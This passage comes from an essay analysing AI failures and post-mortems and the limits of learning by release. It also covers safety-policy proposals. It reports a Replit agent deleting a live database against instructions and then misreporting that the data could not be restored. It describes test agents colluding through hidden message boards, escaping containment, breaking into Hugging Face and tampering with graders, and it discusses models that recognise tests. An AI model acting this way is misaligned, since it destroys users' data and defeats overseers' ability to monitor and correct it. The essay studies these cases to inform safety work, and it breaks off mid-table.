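The two post-mortems also offer limited evidence about whether developers learn from failure. In 2025 Anthropic said it had struggled to tell the first complaints from normal variation in feedback, and promised more sensitive tests. In 2026 it had the same difficulty, and again its tests did not initially reproduce the problem. The causes were different, so the earlier improvements may have worked where Anthropic applied them, but they didn't give the company a general way to notice that its product had got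 worse. It has since promised to have more of its staff use the same version as customers, test every change to Claude Code's instructions more broadly, and release risky changes gradually.

### Grok's old instructions and Replit's deleted database

On 8 July 2025 Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Adolf Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks on the social network X. xAI apologised four days later and said that a change to the software around the model had brought back old instructions, which were active for 16 hours. The instructions told Grok not to be afraid of offending people and to match the tone of the posts it was answering, so it echoed extremist users.

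xAI could have found this with an afternoon of testing, by sending the new version a few dozen hateful posts and reading the replies. It launched its next model, Grok 4, the day after the incident, but its apology did not connect the two, and the timing alone doesn't show that anyone skipped a test to meet the launch date.

xAI also had reason to guard against such a failure, because a similar one had happened in May 2025. Grok had brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and xAI blamed an employee's unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. The company promised stricter reviews of such changes and round-the-clock monitoring. Two months later, those measures either weren't in place or didn't stop another harmful change from running for most of a day.

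The same month, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an AI agent from Replit, a company that lets people create software by describing what they want. Lemkin had told the agent to stop making changes, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then wrongly reported that the data couldn't be restored, and Lemkin recovered it himself.

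Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that such a deletion was unacceptable and should never be possible. Within days the company began separating the agent's working database from the one customers use, as careful software teams have done for decades. Replit could have seen the danger without a long trial by doing a basic hazard analysis of what the agent could delete and what would happen if it did.

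Replit added the safeguard quickly, which shows that it was feasible but not why the company had released the agent without it. Replit may have been hurrying to keep up with rivals, or may have trusted the agent to follow instructions. It advertised the agent to people who couldn't program and could hardly be expected to build the safeguard themselves, though an experienced programmer might say that Lemkin misused an unready product by letting it work on live data.

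### Two products that companies held back

In June 2024, Apple announced a version of Siri, its voice assistant, that would draw on a user's messages and other personal information and take actions inside apps. Apple advertised it with that autumn's iPhones, then postponed it in March 2025. Bloomberg reported that a senior manager had told staff the new features worked properly only two-thirds to 80% of the time. At those rates, someone who made five requests a day would have no failures on only 13% to 33% of days.

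The delay embarrassed Apple, which withdrew an advertisement, gave Siri a new manager and faced lawsuits from customers who said they had bought phones for features that didn't exist. In January 2026 the company announced that its next AI models would be based on Google's Gemini, and promised the new Siri for later that year. Bloomberg had earlier reported that Apple would pay Google about $1 billion a year.

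But Apple could afford to wait. It makes most of its money from devices, and it reported record iPhone sales for the last quarter of 2025 without the new Siri. In the testing-time model, a week of delay costs Apple much less than it costs a company like Anthropic, which depends on new models for most of its revenue. Apple's restraint is therefore weak evidence of what an AI developer would do in the same position.

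Apple rushed the announcement rather than the release. If it had waited to advertise the features until they worked, it would have avoided the lawsuits and much of the embarrassment. Delaying the release didn't make the product reliable by itself. Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, said in June 2025 that the first design could not reach the quality customers needed, so the company had moved to a second one.

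In April 2026, Anthropic limited access to its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected organisations. It explained publicly that the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. According to a press report that month, Anthropic also would not widen access until it could serve the model reliably.

A model that gives excellent answers but is often slow or unavailable is a poor basis for an airline's refund agent, and adding a demanding new model could have slowed Anthropic's existing products. But the report is weak evidence that the company was willing to give up revenue for reliability. A company that can't serve more customers loses little by turning them away, and the security concerns might have led Anthropic to the same decision anyway.

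### How many of the failures came from haste?

The table sorts the six failures by their most likely main cause.

| Failure | Could a feasible test or check have caught it? | Did a schedule override a test or warning? | Did release reveal something no test could? | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o launch, 2024 | Probably | Alleged, and OpenAI denies cutting corners | No | Haste, if the allegations are true, and missing tests |
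| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Yes | OpenAI overrode a warning, but no deadline is known | Little | Missing tests |
| Claude's servers, 2025 | Mostly | No sign of it | Little | Operational faults |
| Claude Code, 2026 | Yes | No sign of it | Yes, that users preferred quality to speed | Operational fault and missing tests |
| Grok, 2025 | Yes | No sign of it | No | Missing tests |
| Replit, 2025 | Yes | Unknown | No | Use of an unready product |

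Only the GPT-4o launch has specific evidence that a company cut testing to meet a date, and that evidence is disputed. The table gives even less support to the idea that these failures were an unavoidable part of learning, because in nearly every case the developer could have found the fault with a test or check that it added, or easily could have added, soon afterwards.

Missing tests may also result from commercial pressure. Someone has to think of a new test, build it and persuade managers to let it block a launch. A team that releases a version every few weeks may never find time for this, even if it runs every test it already has and breaks no rules to meet deadlines. A post-mortem of one release would not reveal this haste, because the decisions that caused it happened months earlier.

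The cases also can't show how often haste causes failures, because they include only failures that became public. Suppose one failure in six involved a rushed release. If companies rush 5% of their releases, rushed releases fail almost four times as often as the others, but if they rush half, rushed releases fail only a fifth as often. Nobody outside the companies knows which share is closer to the truth.

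Failures that users can easily see, such as the decline in Claude Code's quality, also get more publicity. OpenAI and Anthropic publish unusually detailed post-mortems, so their mistakes are easier to study than those of companies that publish nothing. Lawyers and reporters look for evidence of haste, while developers have reasons to leave it out of what they publish.

Cases where caution worked are even harder to count. If a tester finds a serious fault and the company quietly delays the product by two weeks, no customer complains and nobody writes a post-mortem. The public learned about Siri's delay because Apple had already advertised the new features.

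## Does learning from failure still work as AI approaches superhuman capability?

Learning by release can work for an airline's AI refund agent because people notice its failures, find the causes, make lasting repairs, finish them before the next model arrives, and recover from any harm done in the meantime. All five conditions get harder to meet as AI approaches superhuman capability, meaning better performance than the best human experts in a field. For example, a clerk can see that an agent refused a valid refund, but if a system is better at chemistry than any chemist, nobody may be able to tell that one of its designs is dangerous.

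Researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people want, have argued for years, mostly from analogies, about whether trial and error can still work as AI approaches superhuman capability. They got more direct evidence in 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests.

### Why trial and error might stop working

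In most technical fields, engineers try a design, see what goes wrong and change it until it works. The alignment researcher John Wentworth argues in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* that humanity will probably survive powerful AI if this loop works on it, so researchers should concentrate on how the loop could break. The already familiar worries were that a system's abilities might jump so suddenly that the first dangerous version has to be right, or that a system might behave well to deceive the people checking it. Wentworth thinks the loop can also break in more ordinary ways.

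People may hide problems because someone rewards them for it. In Wentworth's example, a software executive pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers stop reporting errors, and customers suffer the same faults. He thinks AI developers create a similar incentive when they train a model on people's ratings, because an answer that only looks right can also earn a good rating. In one experiment, a model controlling a robot hand learned to hold it in front of a ball so that the hand appeared to be grasping the ball.

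Suppose an agent has 100 faults and reviewers can see 80 of them. The developer trains the agent until the reviewers stop finding any. If this repairs 72 faults and teaches the agent to conceal the other eight, 28 remain, including the 20 reviewers couldn't see. The agent is much better than before, but its test results are now perfect, so the reviewers have no failures left to learn from. Something similar happened on a small scale with the GPT-4o update, when users' approval encouraged flattery and then made the flattering version look good in the A/B test.

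Developers can also miss a problem because they never think to ask about it. Wentworth imagines asking an AI system to design a cheap fusion generator for his garage. The generator works perfectly and he publishes the plans, but he never asks whether anyone could turn it into a bomb. No amount of testing it as a generator would prompt him to ask.

Asking an AI system what to worry about helps only if people can check its answer. Wentworth compares people in this position to a medieval lord who watches an enemy make gunpowder. One adviser warns that the powder will explode, and another says it lets the enemy see distant places. The lord doesn't know enough to judge between them, and testing the powder himself would be dangerous. Tests can also miss harm that appears slowly. Engines ran more smoothly on leaded petrol, and a laboratory test could not have shown the damage it did to people over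 decades.

Some goals are also hard to measure. Wentworth quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who contrasts persuading someone to vote for a candidate with helping them decide whether they should. A campaign can learn to persuade by trying many messages and counting votes, but a vote doesn't show whether the voter decided wisely. Similarly, a company that improves a chatbot by measuring how often people return can't tell from that measure whether the chatbot helped them.

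Wentworth considers the objection that large organisations hide problems all the time and humanity has survived. He replies that nobody could easily have destroyed humanity with twentieth-century technology. His argument therefore depends on how much damage a hidden failure could do. It is much weaker for a refund agent with a $500 limit than for a system that can break into other companies' computers.

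In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that developers must succeed on the "first critical try", the first time they run a system that could kill everyone if they got its goals wrong. They can test and correct weaker systems beforehand, but he expects many of the lessons not to carry over. A system that can't overpower its operators may behave well for that reason alone.

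### Can trial and error work in part?

One reader of Wentworth's essay replied that it presents a false choice between a loop that works and one that fails. Training on people's ratings fixes some problems and hides others, so it could still make a system safe enough. Reducing the 100 faults in the example to 28 might be sufficient if none of the 28 could do much harm.

Wentworth answered that companies will make such repairs anyway, because customers complain and engineers fix what they notice. He sees little value in alignment researchers working on problems the market will solve. He also thinks the chance that trial and error alone will fail to align AGI is close to 100%. The critic thought his arguments could not justify that much confidence, and pointed out that Christiano, whose work Wentworth relies on, considers the danger much smaller.

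Wentworth agrees with supporters of early release in thinking that ordinary commercial feedback will fix the faults customers can see. He and his critic disagree about whether the remaining faults will be harmless, and neither can settle that by counting the faults companies have already fixed.

In a 2022 reply to Yudkowsky, Christiano agreed that developers need to succeed on the first critical attempt but rejected the idea that they can learn nothing useful from earlier ones. Developers can experiment on weaker models, including ones with deliberate flaws, to see which methods find and correct the flaws. Aircraft engineers similarly test wings to destruction on the ground, although they have much better reasons to expect a wing to behave the same way in flight than AI developers have to expect a stronger model to behave like a weaker one.

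Christiano's main worry was about institutions. Engineers can't go on building a bridge that keeps falling down, but a company can sell an AI system without first solving its alignment problems, because nothing in the technology forces it to. Commercial pressure would then matter even if the scientific problem were manageable.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who also worked on the agent reliability study, expect people to have more time than Yudkowsky does. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish the invention of a new capability from its adoption, which they expect to take decades. Hospitals, banks and governments have to change their procedures and train staff before they can rely on a new system, and they are especially slow when mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to try a system on minor tasks first, where one that badly misreads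 its instructions would fail before anyone gave it more power.

Waymo and a careful airline both fit this account, but slow adoption protects people only if AI systems stay within the limits their operators set. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents reached computer systems they had no permission to use, and the model mainly responsible had no customers.

### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype it never intended to release, could find and exploit software flaws. The prototype did most of the damage. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says it ran both models as agents in an environment closed off from the internet. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards so that the results would show the models' full ability.

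The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. The agents rarely gave up. They looked for other ways to score, found a way to leave each other messages, and eventually got onto the internet. They guessed that Hugging Face's collections of models and data might hold the answers. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, ran their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

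Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think* summarises an outside investigation, which found that about 1,200 agents that should have worked alone exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that some 700 of them took part in the attack. According to OpenAI, 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among the 198 that no model had solved.

OpenAI had several chances to stop them.

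| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff learned | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission | The activity continued |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alarm, and responders traced it to the test | On-call staff let the test run |
| 5 July | Agents had taken over a shared internal service and caused it to crash | OpenAI closed the gaps it had found and resumed testing on 7 July |
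| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was safe |
| 19–20 July | Another alarm led staff to Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | OpenAI stopped the test and told Hugging Face |

Hugging Face caught and contained the intrusion without knowing who was responsible. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that OpenAI publicly identified its models as responsible five days after Hugging Face announced the break-in. By then the agents had also broken into OpenAI's internal systems and could read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

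The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* describes two months in which nobody realised what the agents were doing, though OpenAI's timeline suggests that several people each noticed part of it. The leaders responsible for handling incidents did not understand the importance of the message board even after the crash in July. OpenAI acknowledged that some early signs could have led to a faster response.

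OpenAI then stopped all work on the research model and rebuilt the affected systems. It restricted its test environments' internet access and greatly expanded its monitoring of models' actions and the reasoning they write out as they work. The most serious alarms now reach staff at any hour. If staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

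The company estimates that its new monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach. But the alarm on 27 June came two weeks before the breach, and staff decided the test could continue. The instruction to pause when in doubt may therefore help more than the extra monitoring.

### When testing itself is dangerous

A longer wait before launch would not have prevented the breach, because the harm happened during testing and OpenAI had no plan to launch the main model. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, said in July that "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm", according to Axios. He expects a capable system with the wrong goals to cause harm during training or testing. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei later proposed legally requiring companies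 to assess risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using it internally.

The earlier model of testing time assumed that testing costs money but does no harm. If each week of testing also carries an expected cost of h from accidents, the best testing time becomes:

t = ln(k·p₀·L / (r + h)) / k

If its tests are harmless, the company that loses $2 million for each week of delay should test for 16 weeks and release with a 4% chance of serious failure. If its tests cause an average of $3 million a week in damage, it should stop after seven weeks and release with a 10% chance of serious failure. Unsafe tests therefore do harm directly and make faults more expensive to find. Such a company would gain more from containing its tests properly than from changing their length.

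### What happened at Anthropic, Meta and Google

KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists similar incidents that other developers disclosed over the next two months. On 30 July, Anthropic said that it had reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had broken into three organisations. On 5 August, Meta said that its Muse model had broken into another company during a test by Irregular, a security start-up. Meta blamed a configuration error that had given the model access to the internet. On 18 September, after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal, Google said that its Gemini model had broken into three companies during a security test in May.

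Such an event can easily stay hidden. If each break-in involved a single test run, then on Anthropic's figures someone who read 1,000 of the 141,000 runs at random would have had only about a 2% chance of seeing one. Developers need to search every run for this kind of behaviour, which they can do only after deciding what to look for.

Anthropic announced its findings nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, so one company's failure may have prompted another to examine its own records. That would be useful learning, though it came after the harm. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei urged every leading AI company to act as if the breach of Hugging Face had been its own, and he committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees.

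The behaviour in OpenAI's incident was not new, though the number of agents was exceptional. OpenAI called the incident an outlier, caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent agents and messages between them. But in May 2026, METR documented 44 incidents in which agents from several companies had deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some had escaped from test environments, invented results or tried to cover their tracks, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Britain's AI Security Institute has since documented more unauthorised actions online by OpenAI and Anthropic models, as Digital Trends' *Anthropic wants everyone to take a chill pill* reports.

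### What if a model knows that it is being tested?

Behavioural tests are useful only if a model behaves roughly the same way outside them. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that models are learning to recognise tests, so evaluators have to guess how those models would behave in ordinary use.

The rule of three, which puts the failure rate below 3/n after n tests without a failure, shows how much this could matter. Suppose the model recognises a share q of the tests and always behaves well in those. Only the others count, and the limit becomes:

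3 / (n(1 − q))

| Tests the model recognises | Useful tests out of 3,000 | Failure rate that testers can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 | Above 0.1% |
| Half | 1,500 | Above 0.2% |
| 90% | 300 | Above 1% |
| 99% | 30 | Above 10% |

The testers don't know q, so they can't tell which row applies. The example also assumes the worst, because a model may recognise a test without changing its behaviour.

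Tests can also overstate risk. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that a model could become more than 100 times less likely to break into systems outside the test when it ran with the instructions and software that customers get. The July test therefore probably exaggerated how often ordinary ChatGPT users would have seen this behavior. It was a better guide to the danger inside the company, where models often run without those protections.

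Developers can still learn a lot from the reasoning that models write out. OpenAI's agents sometimes tried to tamper with their records to trick the automated grader, and they were very open about this in their reasoning. OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers. But a developer that punishes a model for incriminating reasoning could repeat the mistake of Wentworth's executive, because the model might learn to behave the same way without writing that reasoning down.

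### Can people still find the cause?

OpenAI let two METR researchers and a contractor from Redwood Research, another research group, investigate the agents' behaviour. Their findings appear in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They worked on site for six days, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026). The Indian Express reports that OpenAI limited their investigation to the week of the attack, although the behaviour went back to May.

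The investigators had far too much material to read in that time, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that the investigators didn't notice the model lying but were not confident they would have caught it. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, told The Indian Express that the AI analysis was "very credulous" and often accepted the agents' own explanations. Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood contractor, had no strong reason to think the model would sabotage the work, but he doubts that investigators will be able to say the same of future models.

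The investigation still produced a far more detailed explanation than earlier incidents had. According to Mother Jones' account of the findings, the agents were studying how to fool the automated grader, and the attack on Hugging Face became part of that research. OpenAI emphasized the agents' search for the answers more. These explanations are compatible but suggest different fixes, because a developer could hide the answers better and still have agents that attack the grader.

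OpenAI traced part of the behaviour to training, where the trial and error meant to improve the model also taught it how to cheat. When the proper tools were missing or broken, agents had increasingly learned to look for weaknesses in their surroundings, and training had sometimes rewarded them for it. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program without seeing it found a way to copy the original and received full credit.

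### Do repairs last when the system can look for a way round them?

After an engineer fixes a failure, a capable agent with the same goal may search for another way to fail, unlike a bug in a refund program. OpenAI closed the agents' route to the internet on 5 and 6 July, and agents found a new one on 8 July, the day after testing resumed. They also invented a new way to leave messages. OpenAI reports that these agents had been in training while the old message board was open.

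The July repairs failed partly because engineers treated the problem as a security hole. They closed the hole, but the agents still had impossible tasks and a learned habit of looking for help elsewhere. Chang and colleagues advise repairing the shared cause of many faults. That advice applies here, except that the cause lay in the model's training as well as in the surrounding software.

OpenAI's later changes addressed both. The company now uses several independent barriers, so an agent that gets past one should meet another. It also says it is changing its training to discourage cheating and unauthorised access. The barriers are easier to check than the training, because engineers can attack them and see whether they hold. To check the training, OpenAI would have to show that its models no longer try to get out, even in situations its tests don't cover.

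### Less time to fix faults

Developers also use AI to build newer AI. In autumn 2026, Anthropic let METR review its internal data and interview its staff. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were getting better at "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that much of the speedup came from AI's help, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. According to Business Standard, OpenAI says that its agents can complete some research tasks that would take a skilled person several days, but that AI does not yet improve itself without people.

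This shortens the time for repairs only if developers find and fix faults more slowly than they build new models. The table again uses the imaginary company whose new models each start with 100 faults.

| Time between models | Time to remove half the faults | Average number of faults |
|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 4 weeks | 62 |
| 3 weeks | 4 weeks | 78 |
| 3 weeks | 3 weeks | 72 |
| 3 weeks | 2 weeks | 62 |

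If AI doubles the speed of both development and repair, users are no worse off. AI can help with some repairs, as it did when Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug in Claude Code. OpenAI also uses its models to look for weaknesses in its systems.

But some parts of the work are harder to speed up. A rare failure may take months to appear, customers need time to notice it, and managers have to decide what to do about it. OpenAI stopped the test eight weeks after the first sighting of the message board. If its models were improving at twice their earlier pace, as METR estimated for Anthropic, they would have improved as much in those eight weeks as in 16 weeks a year earlier.

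In response, Anthropic plans to wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Two weeks is enough to run many tests, but only a quarter of the time OpenAI needed to understand what its agents were doing. If a flawed model helps design the next one before developers understand the flaw, they may have to check the successor's training as well.

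### Were the incidents of 2026 useful lessons or lucky escapes?

The incidents support the claim that developers can still learn from failure. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, OpenAI found the cause and changed its systems, and other companies disclosed their own incidents. Nobody was hurt. The researchers now know that agents can work together against their instructions in ways that OpenAI had not anticipated when it designed its safeguards.

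Amodei thinks that developers could not have learned this a few years ago. He writes that slowing AI down made little sense in 2023, because models then could not act coherently on their own or carry out serious deception. Studying them to prevent such behaviour would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models a "gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong. This is a good argument for studying powerful models closely but not for releasing them quickly, since the most informative failure of 2026 came from a model that the public never used.

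The less comfortable reading is that OpenAI noticed the problem late and escaped serious consequences for reasons it did not control. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz emphasises the delay, writing that OpenAI trained models for months while they shared a message board. Fortune (2026) reports that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved fairly cautiously. The agents controlled production servers and could probably have done much more damage, but they were focused on a test, and nobody at OpenAI had chosen that focus as a safety measure.

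Amodei fears that an equally misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet within six to 12 months and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. According to Mother Jones, Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, expects very rapid progress over a similar period and thinks another warning may not come before it is too late. Both work closely with the models, but nobody can yet test their forecasts against a record of similar ones.

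Both readings fit the same events because they concern different conditions. OpenAI eventually saw the failure, explained much of it and made repairs. People could also recover from it, but this depended on the agents' goals and abilities in July 2026. A failure by more capable agents might meet the first four conditions but not the last.

Suppose developers need to experience m more failures before they can make a powerful system safe, and each has a probability d of doing irreversible harm. If the risks are independent, the chance of learning everything without a disaster is:

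(1 − d)^m

If each failure had a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a disaster, developers would get through 50 failures without a disaster about 95% of the time. At one in 100, that would fall to 61%, and at one in 20, to 8%. Containment, smaller increases in capability and better defences all reduce the chance that a failure causes a disaster. Learning more from each failure reduces the number of failures.

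Amodei believes that an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the danger. Lifland (2026) replies in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development. He argues that even with AI's help, researchers are more than a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent systems. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years. In terms of the formula, he expects m to be much larger than Amodei does, and we can't tell from the incidents of 2026 which of them is right.

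## Can AI releases be slowed without losing what release teaches?

To give alignment researchers more time, companies have to slow down training, internal use or public release. A company that delays training its next model can keep learning from customers who use its current one. If the company finishes a model but doesn't release it, it learns much less about how ordinary people would use that model.

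Companies and regulators have several options between releasing a model at once and certifying it for years, and they can combine them.

| Arrangement | Problem it addresses | Who can enforce it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release to selected users first | A fault reaches everyone at once | The developer | Later sales |
| Safety case before training or release | Nobody has to show that the system is safe | The developer or a regulator | Expert time, and a halt if the case fails |
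| Evaluators inside the company | Outsiders see too little, too late | The developer, unless a law requires access | Risk to trade secrets |
| Change plan approved in advance | Every update needs a new review | A regulator or business customer | No quick route for unforeseen changes |
| Audits and fines | The company pays too little of the harm | Governments | Paperwork and skilled inspectors |
| Wait before a new model helps build the next | Models improve before anyone has studied them | The developer or a regulator | Slower research |
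| Capability threshold | Capability outruns safeguards | Developers together, or a regulator | Possibly a long halt |

### Selected users first

Anthropic's CEO, Amodei, disclosed in October 2026 that the company had kept its Mythos model from the public for four months, according to Constantin (2026) in *I take responsibility*. Anthropic had trained the model by February and gave it to a few partners to test and strengthen their computer defences. It released the model to the public in June, when its safeguards against hacking were ready. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！* (2026) that Amodei says the staged release gave many companies a head start over AI systems with strong hacking abilities.

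OpenAI moved faster with GPT-6 Astra, giving it to a limited set of organisations on 3 September 2026 and planning to offer it to paying ChatGPT users within days. But it kept the full hacking abilities for a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. A developer can therefore phase in both a model's abilities and access to it.

The benefit of staging depends on how common a fault is. Suppose a chatbot will handle 100 million conversations per week once it is fully released, and the developer first spends four weeks on smaller releases of 10,000, 100,000, one million and ten million conversations.

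| How often the fault occurs | Chance that it appears in the four smaller releases | Failures in the first week of an immediate full release |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 100,000 conversations | almost certain | 1,000 |
| Once in a million | almost certain | 100 |
| Once in ten million | 67% | 10 |
| Once in 100 million | 11% | 1 |

Waiting four weeks would expose most of the faults that frequently cause harm. The rarest faults would usually go undetected, so a developer that fears a single catastrophic failure also needs other protection.

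The calculation assumes that early users resemble later ones and that someone notices the failures. Experts who use Mythos to defend computer networks can show how well it finds software flaws, but they reveal little about how it would answer a distressed teenager. A developer could add a random sample of ordinary users at a later stage, if the model is safe enough for them.

### Safety cases and evaluators inside companies

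Developers can also require a safety case before training continues. In September 2026, OpenAI paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models and said it would resume only when confident it had additional safeguards. That puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue. A full safety case would also require them to write down their argument and answer critics who try to find flaws in it.

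OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants developers to agree on standards for attacking one another's reasoning in this way before they first use a model, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. He also expects today's methods of checking a model's alignment to get worse as models become better at recognising tests, which could weaken the evidence for a safety case when developers need it most.

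In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz wants a much better safety case from Anthropic. Amodei says he believes AI can be built safely and promises that Anthropic would stop if it concluded otherwise, but Mowshowitz finds no explanation of how the company would discover it was wrong.

Evaluators who work inside a company could help answer that question. Unlike outsiders who get a few days' access to a finished model, they can see how the company tests and uses the model internally. They could also record which tests the company planned and then dropped, information that is missing from its post-mortems.

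Anthropic and OpenAI both promised evaluators the same kind of access employees have. Mowshowitz says neither has fully delivered it, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. Their concern is reasonable, since a rival could gain a lot from one leaked training method. But an evaluator who sees only what the company selects is in much the same position as an outside tester. Evaluators also can't stop a release unless the company or a law gives them that power.

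### Approving changes in advance

The FDA can approve software updates to a medical device in advance. In a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test them and what could go wrong. If the FDA approves the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. Congress wrote this power into law in 2022.

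For example, a company might sell software that finds tumours on scans. Its plan could let the company retrain the software on images from a new scanner and release the new version if it still finds at least 95% of the tumours in a test set. If the company also wanted the software to recommend treatments, it would need a new review.

This arrangement keeps much of what companies learn from release, because the company can quickly improve its product after failures in hospitals. An airline could write something similar into its contract for a refund agent. It might accept a new model automatically if the model makes no forbidden payments in 3,000 test requests. By the rule of three, that result would give about 95% confidence that the rate of forbidden payments is below one in 1,000. The airline would need fresh requests each time, because the supplier could train a model to pass the old ones.

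A general chatbot is harder to cover because its developer can't list in advance everything a new model will do differently, and a plan broad enough to permit any new model would offer little protection.

### Audits and fines

Amodei wants government agencies, or organisations they license, to test the most advanced models. His plan would let the regulator ban the release of a model that proved too dangerous, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

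The European Union already has some of these powers. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model, evaluate the model or appoint experts to do so, and order the developer to restrict or withdraw it. The Commission can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Illinois has also passed a law providing for audits and fines. California's law on frontier AI relies more on disclosure, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

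In the model, the best testing time depends heavily on the size of the fine. The company that loses $8 million for each week of delay, and would lose $500 million if its product failed, does best by testing for about two weeks. If a failure always brought a $1 million fine as well, the best testing time would rise by about three hours. A fine of 3% of a year's revenue, at Anthropic's rate in the third quarter of 2026, would be about $2 billion. Even a one-in-five chance of that fine after a failure would raise the best testing time to about eight weeks.

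An audit also has to check what the company does in practice. Mowshowitz thinks companies could easily meet a requirement to write risk reports without taking them seriously. He points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework for California's law and kept a separate one for itself. An auditor who reads only the legal document may miss the rules that staff follow, or fail to notice that they follow none.

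### Waiting before a new model builds the next one

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system helps build a better one, which then helps build a better one still. To slow this process, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed legally requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve future models. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

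An example with invented numbers shows what he fears. The first new model takes 180 days to build, and each later model takes half as long as the one before. Five generations would then take 349 days, and in theory all later generations would follow within another 11 days. The table adds a wait before each new model can start work on its successor.

| Wait | Time for five generations | Most generations per year after that |
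|---|---|---|
| None | 349 days | no limit |
| 14 days | 419 days | 26 |
| 60 days | 649 days | 6 |
| 90 days | 799 days | 4 |

A short wait would hardly affect today's pace but would matter more as development sped up. The table exaggerates the effect, because people and older models could keep working while the newest one waited. Limits such as the supply of chips would also keep real development from accelerating forever.

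Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, which it may lengthen. Safety research is exempt, so staff can use the new model to look for its own faults. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic alone decides which work counts as safety. The same improvement can serve both safety and development. For example, a tool that finds bugs in code would help engineers secure their systems and build the next model.

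### Stopping at a capability threshold

A waiting period applies to every new frontier model, regardless of how dangerous it is. A threshold instead requires action when a model gains a particular ability. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes promises that if a model can do X, the company will have safeguards Y in place, and will delay if it doesn't. For example, X might be the ability to guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction.

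Karnofsky wants developers to pair each threshold with the hardest realistic test of the ability, such as having a model guide an amateur through a safe task of similar difficulty. These tests would be expensive, so developers could use cheaper ones most of the time, as long as failing a cheaper test gave strong evidence that the model would also fail the hard one.

According to Reuters' *OpenAI backs common AI development limits with ‘perplexity’ as key safety metric*, Pachocki proposed on 22 November 2026 that developers agree on limits they won't cross until they have better ways to understand and monitor AI behaviour. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. They wouldn't require anyone to decide in advance which ability is dangerous.

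At each point in a passage it wasn't trained on, a language model gives every possible next token (piece of text) a probability. Its log-perplexity is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next, so a lower score means better prediction. The table converts OpenAI's scores into the typical probability a model gave to the right token, assuming OpenAI used natural logarithms.

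| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What OpenAI associates with the score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5, which could hold a fluent conversation |
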